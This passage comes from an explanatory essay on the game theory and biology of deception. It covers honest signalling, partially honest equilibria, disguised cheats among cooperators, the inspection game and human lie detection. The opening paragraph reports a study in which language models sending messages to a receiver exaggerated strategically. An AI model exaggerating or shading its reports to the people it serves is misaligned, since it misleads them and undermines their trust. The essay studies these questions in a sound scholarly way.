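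This does not show that the models are honest. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages, so it removed the exaggeration automatically. Against such a receiver, switching to vague intervals would have left the sender worse off than revealing everything did. Some of the models could produce the intervals when asked. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in at least 84% of its messages once Hasani Balyani and colleagues told it how many intervals there should be. How these models would behave when vagueness benefits the sender is still an open question.

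### Listening to someone who wants the opposite

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the conflict between sender and receiver takes one simple form. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez studied a wider range by generating games at random, each with three equally likely states of the world, three free signals and three acts. For each state, they compared how the sender and the receiver ranked the acts, then combined the results into a score from 0, where the rankings are reversed in every state, to 1, where they always agree. They searched 1,500 games at each score level for an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts depend on informative signals.

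The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. It did not reach 100% even at the top, because in about one game in nine with full agreement a single act is best in every state, and there is nothing to talk about. At the bottom, it did not fall to zero. This is a simplified game with fully reversed rankings, with the sender's payoff first:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
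|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez report an equilibrium in which the acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58. In one pair of strategies that fits this result, the sender uses signal X in state 1, signal Y in state 3, and either signal with equal probability in state 2. The receiver answers X with act 1, and answers Y with act 2 two-thirds of the time and act 3 the rest.

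The receiver would prefer act 3 in state 1, where it pays 6. But the sender sometimes sends X in state 2, where act 3 pays the receiver nothing. This ambiguity keeps the receiver from exploiting the signal, because act 1 pays more on average after X (about 4.7 against 4). In state 1, the sender gets 5 by sending X and would average 4 by sending Y. In the other two states, the sender gets 2 from either signal.

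This equilibrium is fragile, since the receiver would lose nothing by ignoring the signals and always choosing act 1. Although the rankings are reversed, the conflict is only partial, because in state 1 the same act gives both parties 5, almost as much as the 6 they would get from their favourites. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez don't claim that free signals can inform anyone when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. They also found games with high common interest in which an equilibrium conveyed as little as 0.03 bits. So common interest makes useful talk more likely, but a receiver who knows only how far interests agree can't tell how much a particular message is worth.

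### Who has to pay for honesty

Messages often carry some penalty for the sender, and a penalty can make exaggeration less of a problem. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, studied a sender who always wants the receiver to think the facts are more favourable. Words describe those facts imperfectly. The sender bears one penalty for departing from the wording that literal meaning prescribes, and another for leaving the receiver with a wrong belief. They found that as the first penalty shrinks towards zero, the message comes closer to revealing everything the sender knows. The sender can then choose whatever wording conveys the facts, and adds an enormous exaggeration that the receiver expects and subtracts.

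If lying carries no penalty, full revelation is impossible. When the penalty for a given lie is just above zero, the exaggeration grows roughly in inverse proportion to that penalty, and so does the total penalty the sender bears. Bertomeu and Cheynel add that a sender in that position would probably stay silent if allowed to. Full revelation also requires that claims have no upper limit. If there were a highest possible claim, every sender with fairly good news would end up making it.

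In biology, Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle in 1975, arguing that a signal is honest because it is wasteful. A peacock's train is a burden, so only a male in fine condition can carry a large one, and a peahen can trust it as a sign of his condition. Many biologists doubted this until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to prove it. The idea then spread to research on human courtship, generosity, religious ritual and big-game hunting.

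Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, argue that Grafen's model never supported Zahavi's principle. In that model, honesty depends on how much more a poor-quality male would lose by signalling a little harder, compared with a good one. What the honest male pays is a by-product. Their own mathematics separates the two. Suppose a chick begs for an amount of food z, which is worth B(z) to it, while the parent does best to give a chick in that condition the amount ẑ. Begging for z also has some effect T(z) on the chick, good or bad. The parent can trust the begging if B + T is highest at ẑ, because the chick then gains nothing by asking for more. Near ẑ, T must have the form

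T(z) = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

with ε greater than zero. The second term cancels what the chick would gain by asking for slightly more. The third turns any departure from ẑ into a loss. D is the effect of the signal on a chick that asks for exactly what it should, and D plays no part in where the peak lies. So honest begging can cost the chick something, cost it nothing or even do it good.

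The same is true of people. Children enjoy telling their parents about a good grade and give up nothing by doing so, yet parents can usually believe them, because a child who invents a grade has more to lose than one who tells the truth. Some honest signallers do make a sacrifice to send their signals, but the handicap principle is wrong that this sacrifice keeps them honest.

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tested the two accounts with 196 students in Budapest. Some players were secretly high-quality and others low-quality, and each sent one of two signs to a receiver. The receiver could hand over a prize worth 1,200 forints, and won money by giving it to high-quality players and refusing the rest. The experimenters varied whether a high-quality player paid 100 forints for the stronger sign, got it free or earned 100 by using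 it. Separately, they varied how much more the stronger sign cost than the weaker one. The extra cost was zero for everyone, 1,500 forints for everyone, or 1,500 for low-quality players and 200 for high-quality ones.

Signals matched quality 71% of the time in the last of these conditions, 56% when the difference was 1,500 for everyone, and 49% when there was no difference. The cost to honest players had no significant effect (59% when they earned money by signalling, 57% when it was free and 60% when they paid). This favours the trade-off account, though the comparison was a little uneven. The experimenters moved the honest player's cost by only 100 forints either way, which was small relative to the prize, while the extra cost for low-quality players was larger than the prize. Signals were also far from completely honest, and even in the best condition receivers made the right decision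 only 58% of the time.

### Begging that is mostly false

When a sender can gain more from a false signal than it loses by sending it, complete honesty breaks down, but a partially honest equilibrium like the one in the earlier mating example may replace it. The clearest case is the Sir Philip Sidney game, devised by the biologist John Maynard Smith and named after an Elizabethan soldier said to have given his water to a dying man who needed it more. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes it as a game between a parent with some food and a child who may be needy or healthy. Only the child knows which. The child can send a signal at a cost c or stay silent, and the parent then gives the food or keeps it.

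A child that gets the food has a fitness of 1, whether it is needy or healthy. Without the food, a needy child has a fitness of 1 − a and a healthy one has 1 − b, where a is larger than b. Giving the food away lowers the parent's fitness by d. Because parent and child are related, each also values the other's fitness at k times its own. In this example, k = 0.5, d = 0.3, a = 0.9, b = 0.4 and c = 0.05, and a quarter of all children are needy.

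The parent wants to feed only needy children when a ≥ d/k ≥ b, which holds here because d/k is 0.6. But a healthy child also gains 0.4 from the food and counts its parent's loss as 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, for a net gain of 0.25, and it loses only 0.05 by signalling. If parents fed every child that signalled, all the healthy children would signal too, and the signal would no longer show which children were needy. On average a child gains 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525 from the food, which the parent counts as 0.2625. That is less than the 0.3 the parent loses by giving, so parents would stop giving, and children would then have no reason to signal. But if only needy children signalled, parents should respond, and healthy children would again gain by signalling.

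The cycle has a resting point where both sides mix their behaviour. For the parent to be willing either to give or to refuse after a signal, the needy share of signallers, x, must make the two equally good:

x = (d − kb) / (k(a − b)) = (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4.

A quarter of all children are needy, and all of them signal. If they make up 40% of the signallers, then 62.5% of all children signal. The other 60% of signallers are healthy children falsely signalling need. They make up 37.5% of all children, which is half of the healthy ones.

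A healthy child must do equally well whether it signals or stays silent. If parents feed a fraction q of the signallers, a healthy child that signals gains 0.25q on average and loses 0.05, so q = c / (b − kd) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, or one signaller in five. A needy child gains 0.75 when fed, so it keeps signalling because its average gain of 0.15 exceeds the 0.05 it loses.

Signals in this partially honest equilibrium still give the parent some information. A signal raises the chance of need from 25% to 40%, and silence rules need out. But the parent gains nothing by listening, because enough healthy children signal to leave it indifferent between giving and refusing after every signal. A parent that never gave anything would do equally well against the same children. The needy children, however, do benefit in this equilibrium.

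Signals don't become more honest if signallers lose somewhat more by sending them, because that loss, c, isn't in the formula for x. If c doubles to 0.1, parents feed two signallers in five instead of one, but 60% of the signals are still false. The formula does include what the parent loses by giving. If that loss were 0.4 instead of 0.3, x would rise to 0.8 and only one signal in five would be false, because a parent with more to lose from a mistake needs better odds before it will give at all.

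Complete honesty becomes possible once signalling costs a healthy child at least 0.25. In Maynard Smith's game, signalling costs needy children the same amount, which makes honesty look like a handicap. By Számadó and Zachar's reasoning, that is an accident of the set-up. If only healthy children faced the 0.25 cost, they would stay silent and needy children would signal for free, so no child would incur a cost.

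### Which outcome evolution reaches

Populations may be unlikely to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Kane and Zollman used simulations to compare how often honest and partially honest signalling emerge. They drew 1,000 random versions of the game in which a costly signal could be fully honest. They started each game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies and let successful strategies spread over 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting mixture led to honest signalling. Many populations ended up with no communication. The partially honest equilibrium emerged considerably more often in a separate set of 1,000 random games, in which signal costs were too low to guarantee honesty.

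They then gave the child two signals in the same game, one costly enough to be fully honest and one not. In the vast majority of these games, populations were more likely to arrive at the lower-cost, partly false signal. The honest signal did better only when it cost barely more than honesty required and the other cost almost nothing. Signals with very low costs do badly in any case, because as the cost c approaches zero, parents at the equilibrium respond to hardly any signallers and it becomes difficult for a population to reach that equilibrium.

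These results count against the handicap principle more than against honesty in general. In Kane and Zollman's simulations, honest and dishonest signallers always lose the same amount by sending a signal. They did not test a case in which only dishonest signallers lose anything, and they say that other explanations of honest signalling remain to be compared. Their parameters were random numbers between 0 and 1, and nobody knows whether values in nature are similar. The model also leaves out mutation and chance events. Strategies near the partially honest equilibrium tend to circle it without settling, so a real population might show far more or far fewer than 60% false signals at any moment.

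A similar dispute concerns fights, where the conflict of interest is sharper than between parent and child. In a model by Magnus Enquist, two animals want the same thing, each knows whether it is weak or strong, and each sends a free signal before deciding whether to attack. A weak animal can bluff by sending the signal that strong animals use. Enquist showed that signals can stay honest if a bluffer cannot escape in time when a strong opponent attacks. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, argues that honest animals and bluffers can also coexist through frequency dependence, in which the benefit of a strategy depends on how common it is. Here, bluffing is beneficial only while it is rare.

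Two other teams had simulated Enquist's game and found that no mixture of honesty and bluffing evolved, and one of them found no honest signalling either. Számadó reran the simulations with the full set of possible strategies, as the critics had asked, and both honest populations and mixtures of honesty and bluffing evolved readily. Much of the difference came from the starting populations, since communication arose more easily in those that began with a few strategies than in those that began with a random mix of all of them. Which start is more realistic remains an open question, though few real populations can have begun with every possible strategy.

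### Evidence from animals and laboratories

Animals do bluff. Számadó cites cases from mantis shrimps, fiddler crabs and American goldfinches, as well as work by Akçay and colleagues in which less aggressive individuals overused threat displays and more aggressive ones underused them. These cases show that false signals survive alongside true ones, but not that the two are in balance as the models require. Showing that would take evidence that bluffers and honest animals do about equally well, and that bluffers do worse when they become more common.

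Measurements of signal costs mostly count against the handicap principle. Kane and Zollman list studies of begging nestlings, crowing roosters and displaying bowerbirds that failed to find the substantial costs it requires, along with one study of begging that did find a high cost. Low costs fit the partially honest equilibrium and the trade-off account equally well, since in the latter honest signals can cost nothing if lying is costly enough. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a lie would cost an honest animal, which is much harder to measure. In *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017) studied a cooperative cichlid fish in which the reactions of other fish keep a signal honest. They remark that theory has driven the field largely because evidence has been so difficult to obtain.

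In experiments with people, researchers can set the costs themselves. Számadó, Samu and Takács describe an experiment by Rubin and colleagues, whose subjects played a signalling game with the payoffs of a partially honest equilibrium and developed partly informative communication. Rubin and colleagues compared this game with one in which the players' interests agreed, so we can't tell from the result whether the cost of the signal or the trade-off facing liars was responsible.

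When Kane and Zollman wrote, nobody had identified a partially honest equilibrium in a wild population. They point out that biologists may have overlooked one, because it can look like an honest system with some noise. A nestling that begs when it is full could be making a mistake, and so could a parent that ignores a hungry one. Researchers could look for the difference in data they already have, because in a partially honest equilibrium healthy young differ in whether they beg and parents differ in whether they respond.

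## Why cooperation rewards those who only seem to cooperate

Just as a well-fed nestling can gain by begging, a cheat can gain by seeming cooperative. The cheat comes out ahead if the trick works often enough to make up for what the cheat loses by trying it. Whether the trick lasts depends on what happens to a population once many of its members use it.

### Gross and subtle cheating

In his 1971 paper, Trivers distinguished gross cheaters, who take help and give nothing back, from subtle cheaters, who reciprocate but try to give a little less than they get. Suppose Tomas lends Mara his lorry ten times a year and she lends him hers eight times. Both may still be better off than if they had never met, so Tomas would be foolish to end the arrangement over two trips. He would also have to keep count to notice the difference, and even then it might only mean that he had needed a lorry less often.

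Trivers expected cheats to evolve better ways of faking feelings, and other people to evolve better ways of detecting the fakes. If people help each other partly out of sympathy, gratitude and guilt, cheats can gain by faking these feelings. A cheat who acts guilty can persuade a wronged friend that the cheating is over when it is about to start again. Selection should then favour people who can tell real guilt from fake guilt, which in turn favours cheats who fake it more convincingly. Trivers gave no mathematical model of this process, and his argument leaves open whether cheats or cooperators come out ahead.

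### A population with disguised cheats

McNally and Jackson gave the question a simple mathematical form. Members of a very large population meet in pairs and play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player can pay a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. There are three strategies:

- Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help others. They make mistakes, and help an open cheat in a share s of their interactions.
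- Honest defectors never help and do nothing to hide it.
- Tactical deceivers never help either, but pay a cost d to hide the fact, for example by waiting until nobody is watching or by lying about what they did. The disguise works with probability q.

When the disguise fails, a cooperator can still make the ordinary mistake. It therefore helps a deceiver in a share e = q + (1 − q)s of their interactions. If x_C, x_T and x_H are the population shares of cooperators, tactical deceivers and honest defectors, the average payoffs per round are

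cooperator: (b − c)x_C − c·e·x_T − c·s·x_H

deceiver: b·e·x_C − d

honest defector: b·s·x_C.

McNally and Jackson's main example has b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, which gives a single encounter the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma table near the start. Without deceivers, cooperation holds up well, since a lone honest defector among cooperators gets 0.3 while they get 1. A lone cooperator among honest defectors loses 0.1, so a single cooperator can't start cooperation, but it spreads once cooperators make up more than an eighth of the population.

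A deceiver whose disguise works 80% of the time gets help from cooperators in 84% of interactions, so its payoff is 1.26 − d, where d is the payoff lost by deceiving. If d is less than 0.26, deceivers do better than cooperators, who get 1, and spread until no cooperators remain. With nobody left to fool, each deceiver gets −d while an honest defector gets 0, so honest defectors take over.

If the disguise works only half the time, a deceiver gets at most 0.9 and can't invade, even if deceiving is free. In general, the payoffs imply that a rare deceiver does better than the cooperators around it only if

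q > 1 − (c − d) / (b(1 − s)).

Among cheats, conditional cooperation rewards disguise over a wide range of conditions. For example, at q = 0.5, a deceiver among cooperators does better than an honest defector as long as the cost of deceiving, d, is less than 0.6. But Step 4 needs some care, because at d = 0.2 the disguise has to work more than 75% of the time for disguised cheating to do better than honest cooperation.

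### How deceivers might last

In this version of the model, deceivers either fail to invade or cause their own extinction. McNally and Jackson suggest that deceivers could persist if cooperators became better at detecting deception as it became more common, perhaps by learning from experience. The simplest way to write this is q = 1 − x_T, where q is the chance that a deception succeeds and x_T is the proportion of deceivers in the population. That chance falls from nearly 1 when deceivers are very rare to nearly 0 when they make up almost the whole population.

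A rare deceiver now gets b − d against the cooperators' b − c, so it can invade whenever deceiving costs less than cooperating. At the other extreme, a lone cooperator in a population of deceivers sees through the disguises but still makes its ordinary mistakes, and gets −cs. The deceivers around it get −d. The cooperator does better if −cs > −d, which means that d must be greater than cs, or 0.1 in the example. (McNally and Jackson's paper prints this inequality the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

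The two strategies do equally well at a point between these extremes. When only cooperators and deceivers are present, q equals the cooperators' share, x. With d = 0.2, a cooperator's payoff is 0.4x² + 0.7x − 0.1 and a deceiver's is 1.2x² + 0.3x − 0.2. The payoffs are equal when x is about 0.68, so the population settles at a stable mix of 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers. An honest defector entering this population would get only 0.20.

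The average payoff falls from 1 in a population of cooperators to 0.56, for deceivers as well as cooperators. The first deceiver got 1.3, but later ones get much less than they would if everyone cooperated. Cooperators still help deceivers in about three-quarters of their encounters, so they are far from immune to deception even when they allow for it.

The same payoffs give the balance for other costs of deceiving:

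| Cost of deceiving, d | Cooperators | Deceivers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 32% | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 81% | 19% | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 91% | 9% | 0.87 |

Everyone, including deceivers, ends up better off when deceiving carries a heavy penalty. McNally and Jackson also found conditions under which deceivers become so common that honest defectors can invade, and cooperation collapses as before.

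### Deception in 24 primate species

McNally and Jackson predicted from this version of the model that species that cooperate in more ways would show more deception, because they offer deceivers more openings. They tested this on 24 primate species, from prosimians (lemurs and their relatives) to apes. They measured deception using Byrne and Whiten's 1990 catalogue of tactical deception, which was based on a survey of primate experts, and added later reports from the literature. They measured cooperation by giving each species a point for each of three behaviours: forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young.

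The analysis controlled for how closely the species are related and for the number of published papers on each one, since well-studied species have more behavior of every kind on record. It also controlled for neocortex size relative to the rest of the brain, because earlier work had linked a large neocortex to deception.

Among free-ranging animals, each extra form of cooperation was associated with an increase of 0.96 in log(deception frequency + 1) (standard error 0.34, p = 0.010). If the logarithm is natural, this corresponds to multiplying the frequency plus one by about 2.6. Including captive animals gave a smaller but more precise estimate of 0.72 (standard error 0.23, p = 0.005). The neocortex ratio had no significant effect in either analysis, and replacing it with absolute neocortex volume hardly changed the results for cooperation.

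McNally and Jackson call these results initial support for their hypothesis and warn against treating them as an authoritative test. Almost all the records of deception are anecdotes, so observers may have seen what they expected. Scoring a behaviour as present or absent also ignores how often animals do it. The catalogue also covers every kind of deception, including over food and mates. Primates that form alliances and look after each other's young probably interact more, which gives them more occasions to deceive whether or not their cooperation is conditional. A sharper test would check the model's prediction that deception should be more common where cooperation requires a greater sacrifice.

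### Does detection have to improve?

The assumption that q = 1 − x_T guarantees that deceivers can invade, because nobody catches the first one. If cooperators saw through 30% of disguises even when deceivers were very rare, a deceiver whose payoff fell by 0.2 from deceiving would do worse than the cooperators, and deceivers would not spread. The assumption also guarantees that deceivers can't take over completely, as long as deceiving lowers a deceiver's payoff more than occasional mistakes lower a cooperator's. One could fairly object that McNally and Jackson built the lasting mixture of cooperators and deceivers into the model.

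The objection has less force against step 4 itself, which says only that there is something to gain by seeming cooperative. A good enough disguise benefits the deceiver at first, even if detection never improves. But the objection does bear on whether deception is a *standing* problem or a passing one, which ends when deception either fails or ruins everybody. So it matters whether deceivers can last in models that don't make this assumption.

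*Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) simulates conditional cooperators who recognise an open defector with probability p but never detect a deceiver, however common deceivers become. The players sit on a square grid of up to 6,000 by 6,000 places, and each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns 0. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 1 + r, and the cooperator loses r. Deceiving takes γ off a player's payoff. After each game, a neighbour may copy the player's strategy, and is much more likely to do so if that strategy earned more than its own.

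With r = 0.3, perfect recognition of open defectors and a small penalty for deceiving, the three strategies replace one another in a cycle across the grid. Cooperators replace open defectors, whom they recognise and refuse to help. Deceivers replace cooperators. Open defectors are the deceivers' main rivals and replace them because they avoid the penalty for deceiving. None of the three wins, so deceivers persist although detection never improves.

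Because of this circular chase, raising the cost of deceiving increases the share of deceivers, up to a point. Roughly, deceivers advance more slowly, so more cooperators survive and clear away the open defectors who would otherwise have displaced the deceivers. Once open defectors have died out, higher costs reduce the share of deceivers, and above a cost of about 0.4 only cooperators remain. Better recognition of open defectors can also fail to help cooperators. At γ = 0.2, over much of the range, cooperators lose as much to the deceivers who replace open defectors as they gain by refusing those defectors. In a harsher dilemma (r = 0.7), under some conditions, cooperators take over the whole grid at a middling recognition rate but share it with deceivers at a higher one.

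This result depends on the neighbourhoods. Szolnoki and Perc note that the three strategies can also balance in a population where everyone meets everyone. However, when cooperators always recognise open defectors, any small departure from that balance grows under the equation McNally and Jackson used to model how successful strategies spread. The result therefore drops one assumption but relies on another, that individuals interact with only a few neighbours, though this condition is not an unusual one.

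### Deceivers in a shared pool of knowledge

The simulations in *The evolution of deception* make deceiving harder as open defection spreads. A hundred agents choose whether to contribute to a common pool representing shared knowledge. Contributions are tripled and shared equally among everyone who takes part. Defectors contribute nothing, while deceivers pretend to contribute, like someone who posts false information. Agents can also stay out of the game for a small fixed payoff, or become punishers. Peer-punishers pay for each defector they punish, and pool-punishers pay a fixed amount in advance.

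Deceivers escape both kinds of punishment, but have to pay to keep up their story. Without anyone to investigate them, the cost of deceiving is proportional to

(number of agents who appear to cooperate) × (share of open defectors) × (1 − skill),

where skill is the deceiver's ability to communicate, from 0 to 1. The second factor stands for distrust. Because deceivers pass for cooperators, replacing a cooperator with a deceiver doesn't raise the cost at all. When there are no open defectors, everybody trusts everybody and deceiving is free.

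Without deceivers in the game, peer-punishers made up more than 99% of the population in the long run, even though every simulation started with only defectors. When deception was available, all the cooperative strategies together made up about 19%, deceivers 29% and open defectors 32%. Most of the rest stayed out of the game. Open defection presumably returned because deceivers had displaced the punishers who kept it down. Agents occasionally tried a random strategy, so no strategy could disappear for good, but that alone would not keep deceivers at 29%.

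Adding interrogators, who look for deceivers and punish them, helped little when other agents were responsible for punishing open defectors. Cooperative strategies stayed at about 19–20%, and dropped to 13–14% when the same agents combined interrogation with pool-punishment. Only agents who interrogated suspected deceivers and also punished defectors one by one restored cooperation, to 77%, and only when agents always copied a more successful strategy. Cooperation reached just 28% when the tendency to copy was finite (1,000 on the model's scale), so the recovery looks rather fragile. Even against these interrogators, deceivers took over completely when their skill approached its maximum.

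Heavier penalties for deception reduced the number of deceivers wherever interrogators could impose them. But they increased cooperation only when the same agents dealt with both deceivers and open defectors, because removing deceivers doesn't help cooperators if open defectors replace them. In the version with pool-punishment, the penalty had to exceed 800, a thousand times its normal value, before cooperation increased.

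### Cheats who can choose their moment

The deceivers in all these models defect every time, whether or not anyone believes them. A cleverer cheat would defect only when the deception had worked. Heller and Mohlin (2019) model such players in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*. Each player has preferences, which may differ from what would make it succeed, and a level of mental skill. Higher levels of skill take more resources. A more skilled player has some chance of deceiving a less skilled one. If it does, it sees what its partner wants and can make the partner believe anything about what it will do. If the deception fails, or if the two are equally skilled, each sees the other's preferences and plays its best reply.

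A deceiver knows before it acts whether the deception has worked, so after a failure it can cooperate like everyone else. This makes deception profitable at much lower success rates. Let k be the amount by which a given level of skill reduces a player's payoff, and q the chance that it fools a player at the lowest level. Heller and Mohlin prove that universal cooperation is stable if and only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is no larger than the smallest value of k/q. In the prisoner's dilemma used above, that gain is 0.5, so a skill that works half the time is worth having if it reduces the player's payoff by less than 0.25. McNally and Jackson's deceiver could not profit from a disguise that worked half the time, even if the disguise did not reduce its payoff at all.

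Heller and Mohlin's main result seems to show that cooperation doesn't reward deceivers. In games where no two outcomes tie, everyone in a stable population chooses the action that maximizes the total payoff, and nobody develops the skill to deceive. But if deception takes too little effort for such a population to be stable, a prisoner's dilemma has no stable population, and strategies and skills keep changing. Trivers's contest between cheats and those who detect them could be a process of this sort.

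The result also depends on what players can see when nobody is deceiving them. In a population of defectors, newcomers who recognise each other's preferences can cooperate among themselves and defect on everyone else, and so do better than the rest. In an earlier version of the paper, Heller and Mohlin (2015) also considered players who cannot see the preferences of equally skilled partners. Mutual defection can then be stable too. That version also includes Hawk-Dove, a game in which each player wants the other to back down. If preferences can depend on the partner's type, this game allows a stable population in which more skilled players exploit less skilled ones indefinitely. The exploiters don't take over because the burden of their extra skill cancels out what they gain by it.

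## Checking whether a partner is honest

Tomas can protect himself from damp coffee by paying someone to open the sacks. If inspections were free and never wrong, he would inspect every shipment, and Mara would have nothing to gain by lying. Step 5 of the argument is that real checks cost something and sometimes fail, so some deception remains. The inspection game, a standard model in game theory, shows how much remains in a simple case.

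### The inspection game

Suppose an inspection costs Tomas 1 per shipment and always reveals the truth. If he pays for dry coffee and gets damp coffee, he loses 20. Mara gains 5 from a lie that he doesn't check. If he does check it, she loses 15 in fines and lost business. Each decides without knowing what the other will do. The table gives Mara's payoff first.

| | Tomas inspects | Tomas doesn't inspect |
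|---|---|---|
| Mara lies | −15, −1 | 5, −20 |
| Mara is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium is one in which Tomas and Mara are both unpredictable, because no pair of fixed habits is stable. If Tomas always inspected, Mara would never lie and he would be wasting his money. If he then stopped, she would lie every time and he would have to start again.

Let x be the share of shipments about which Mara lies. Tomas loses 20x on average if he doesn't inspect, and 1 if he does. The two are equal when

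x = 1/20 = 5%.

If Mara lied more often than this, Tomas would inspect everything, and if she lied less often he would inspect nothing.

Now let y be the share of shipments Tomas inspects. Honesty gives Mara 0, and a lie gives her 5(1 − y) − 15y = 5 − 20y on average. These are equal when

y = 5/20 = 25%.

Mara lies about one shipment in twenty, and Tomas inspects one in four, so three-quarters of her lies succeed. Because Mara might lie, Tomas is worse off by 1 per shipment, which is the price of an inspection. Mara does no better on average than if she were always honest.

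In general, the rate of deception equals the checker's loss from making a check divided by his loss from being fooled. The rate of checking equals the liar's gain from an unchecked lie divided by the sum of that gain and her loss when caught. Mara's stakes therefore determine how often Tomas checks, and his determine how often she lies. The sociologist Heiko Rauhut calls this the "strategic incentive effect" in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015).

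It has a surprising consequence for penalties:

| | Mara lies | Tomas inspects | Lies that succeed, as a share of shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 5% | 25% | 3.75% |
| Mara loses 45 when caught | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| An inspection costs 0.5 | 2.5% | 25% | 1.9% |

Tripling Mara's loss lets Tomas inspect less but doesn't make her more honest, so slightly more lies get through. Halving the cost of an inspection halves the lying.

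*Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a seller who may deliver a worse AI model than promised and a buyer who can pay to test it. It finds that when testing is effective and cheap enough to be worthwhile, there is again no equilibrium in which both sides act predictably. If testing becomes more expensive, the buyer demands a better test result before accepting the model, and the seller may have more reason to deceive.

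### Do heavier penalties really change nothing?

The result depends on Tomas being unable to commit in advance. If he could publicly bind himself to inspecting 26% of shipments, Mara would stop lying, and he would spend 0.26 per shipment instead of losing 1. A heavier penalty would then help, because if Mara lost 45 when caught, a promise to inspect 11% would be enough. But once Mara is honest, every inspection wastes money, so Tomas is tempted to skip it.

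The game also assumes that inspections never miss a lie. If they caught only 80% of lies, Mara would misreport 6.25% of shipments and Tomas would inspect about 31%. An inspector who caught fewer than 5% of lies wouldn't be worth paying even if Mara lied every time.

Finally, the players have to know each other's stakes and respond to them exactly. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested 196 participants in Leipzig to see whether people do this. In each of 30 rounds, two participants could steal from each other, and each had an inspector. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector gave up 5 points to check and earned 10 for catching a theft. The fine was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half, and a second experiment reversed the order.

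With these payoffs, theft should stay at 50% whatever the fine, while inspections should fall from 83% under the low fine to 20% under the high one. Inspections fell, but by less than predicted. Theft fell too, and the fine seems to have had a larger effect on theft than on inspections. Under the high fine, inspectors checked more often than the equilibrium requires, so stealing had a lower expected payoff than not stealing. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because their strategic reasoning is limited.

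Penalties can also matter when nobody reasons. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates citizens and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. In a very large population, crime and inspection circle around the equilibrium without settling. When crime is rare, inspectors stop inspecting, which lets crime return. In a smaller population, chance disturbs these cycles until one behaviour dies out. Crime tended to disappear when penalties were either heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime, and middling penalties were least effective. If inspectors were very scarce, the size of the penalty made no difference.

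Nobody in this model can try a behaviour that has died out, whereas in a real population crime could return after disappearing. The claim that heavier penalties do nothing holds only under narrow conditions. The claim that they make receivers less careful has more support, since inspections also fell in Leipzig.

When there are many receivers, each also has a reason to leave the checking to others. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) models a game with deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators. When a truth-teller meets an investigator, both communicate honestly, but verification lowers the investigator's payoff. Truth-tellers therefore do better than investigators when deceivers are rare, and investigators can disappear from the population even though they helped to keep deceivers rare.

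### Paying to find an honest partner

The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asks whether a purely self-interested person would want a conscience. A blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing at the time, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage. Others can trust such a person in dealings where they would avoid somebody who lies smoothly.

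Cheats would find no partners if everyone could see at a glance who had a conscience, and would do better than honest people if nobody could. Between these extremes, people can recognise honesty, but only with some effort. A simple model of this case uses the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 1 each and a cooperator who meets a cheat gets −0.5. Suppose a cooperator can give up 0.15 to find out who is honest and then pair up with another cooperator, which leaves 0.85. If cooperators make up a share x of the population, pairing up blindly gives a cooperator x − 0.5(1 − x) = 1.5x − 0.5 on average. The two are equal when x is 90%.

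If cooperators make up more than 90% of the population, none of them inspect, so cheats get 1.5 from every cooperator they meet and become more common. If cooperators make up less than 90%, they all inspect, so cheats meet only one another and get 0. The population therefore balances at 10% cheats, which is what a cooperator loses by inspecting (0.15) divided by what it loses by meeting a cheat instead of a cooperator (1.5). This is the same ratio as in the inspection game. A conscience can become common in such a population but not universal, because people stop checking for one when nearly everyone has it.

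All this requires that people can recognise an honest partner if they make the effort. Frank and two colleagues later let strangers talk for half an hour before playing a single prisoner's dilemma, and the players predicted one another's choices better than chance. Most research on the question has tested the narrower ability to tell a lie from a truth by watching and listening to the speaker.

### How well people spot lies

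*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 published and unpublished documents, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 messages from 4,435 senders. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 messages lasting just under a minute, usually on video. The judges did not know the senders and had no training, no lie detector and no way to check what they heard. In nearly all the studies, half of the messages were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

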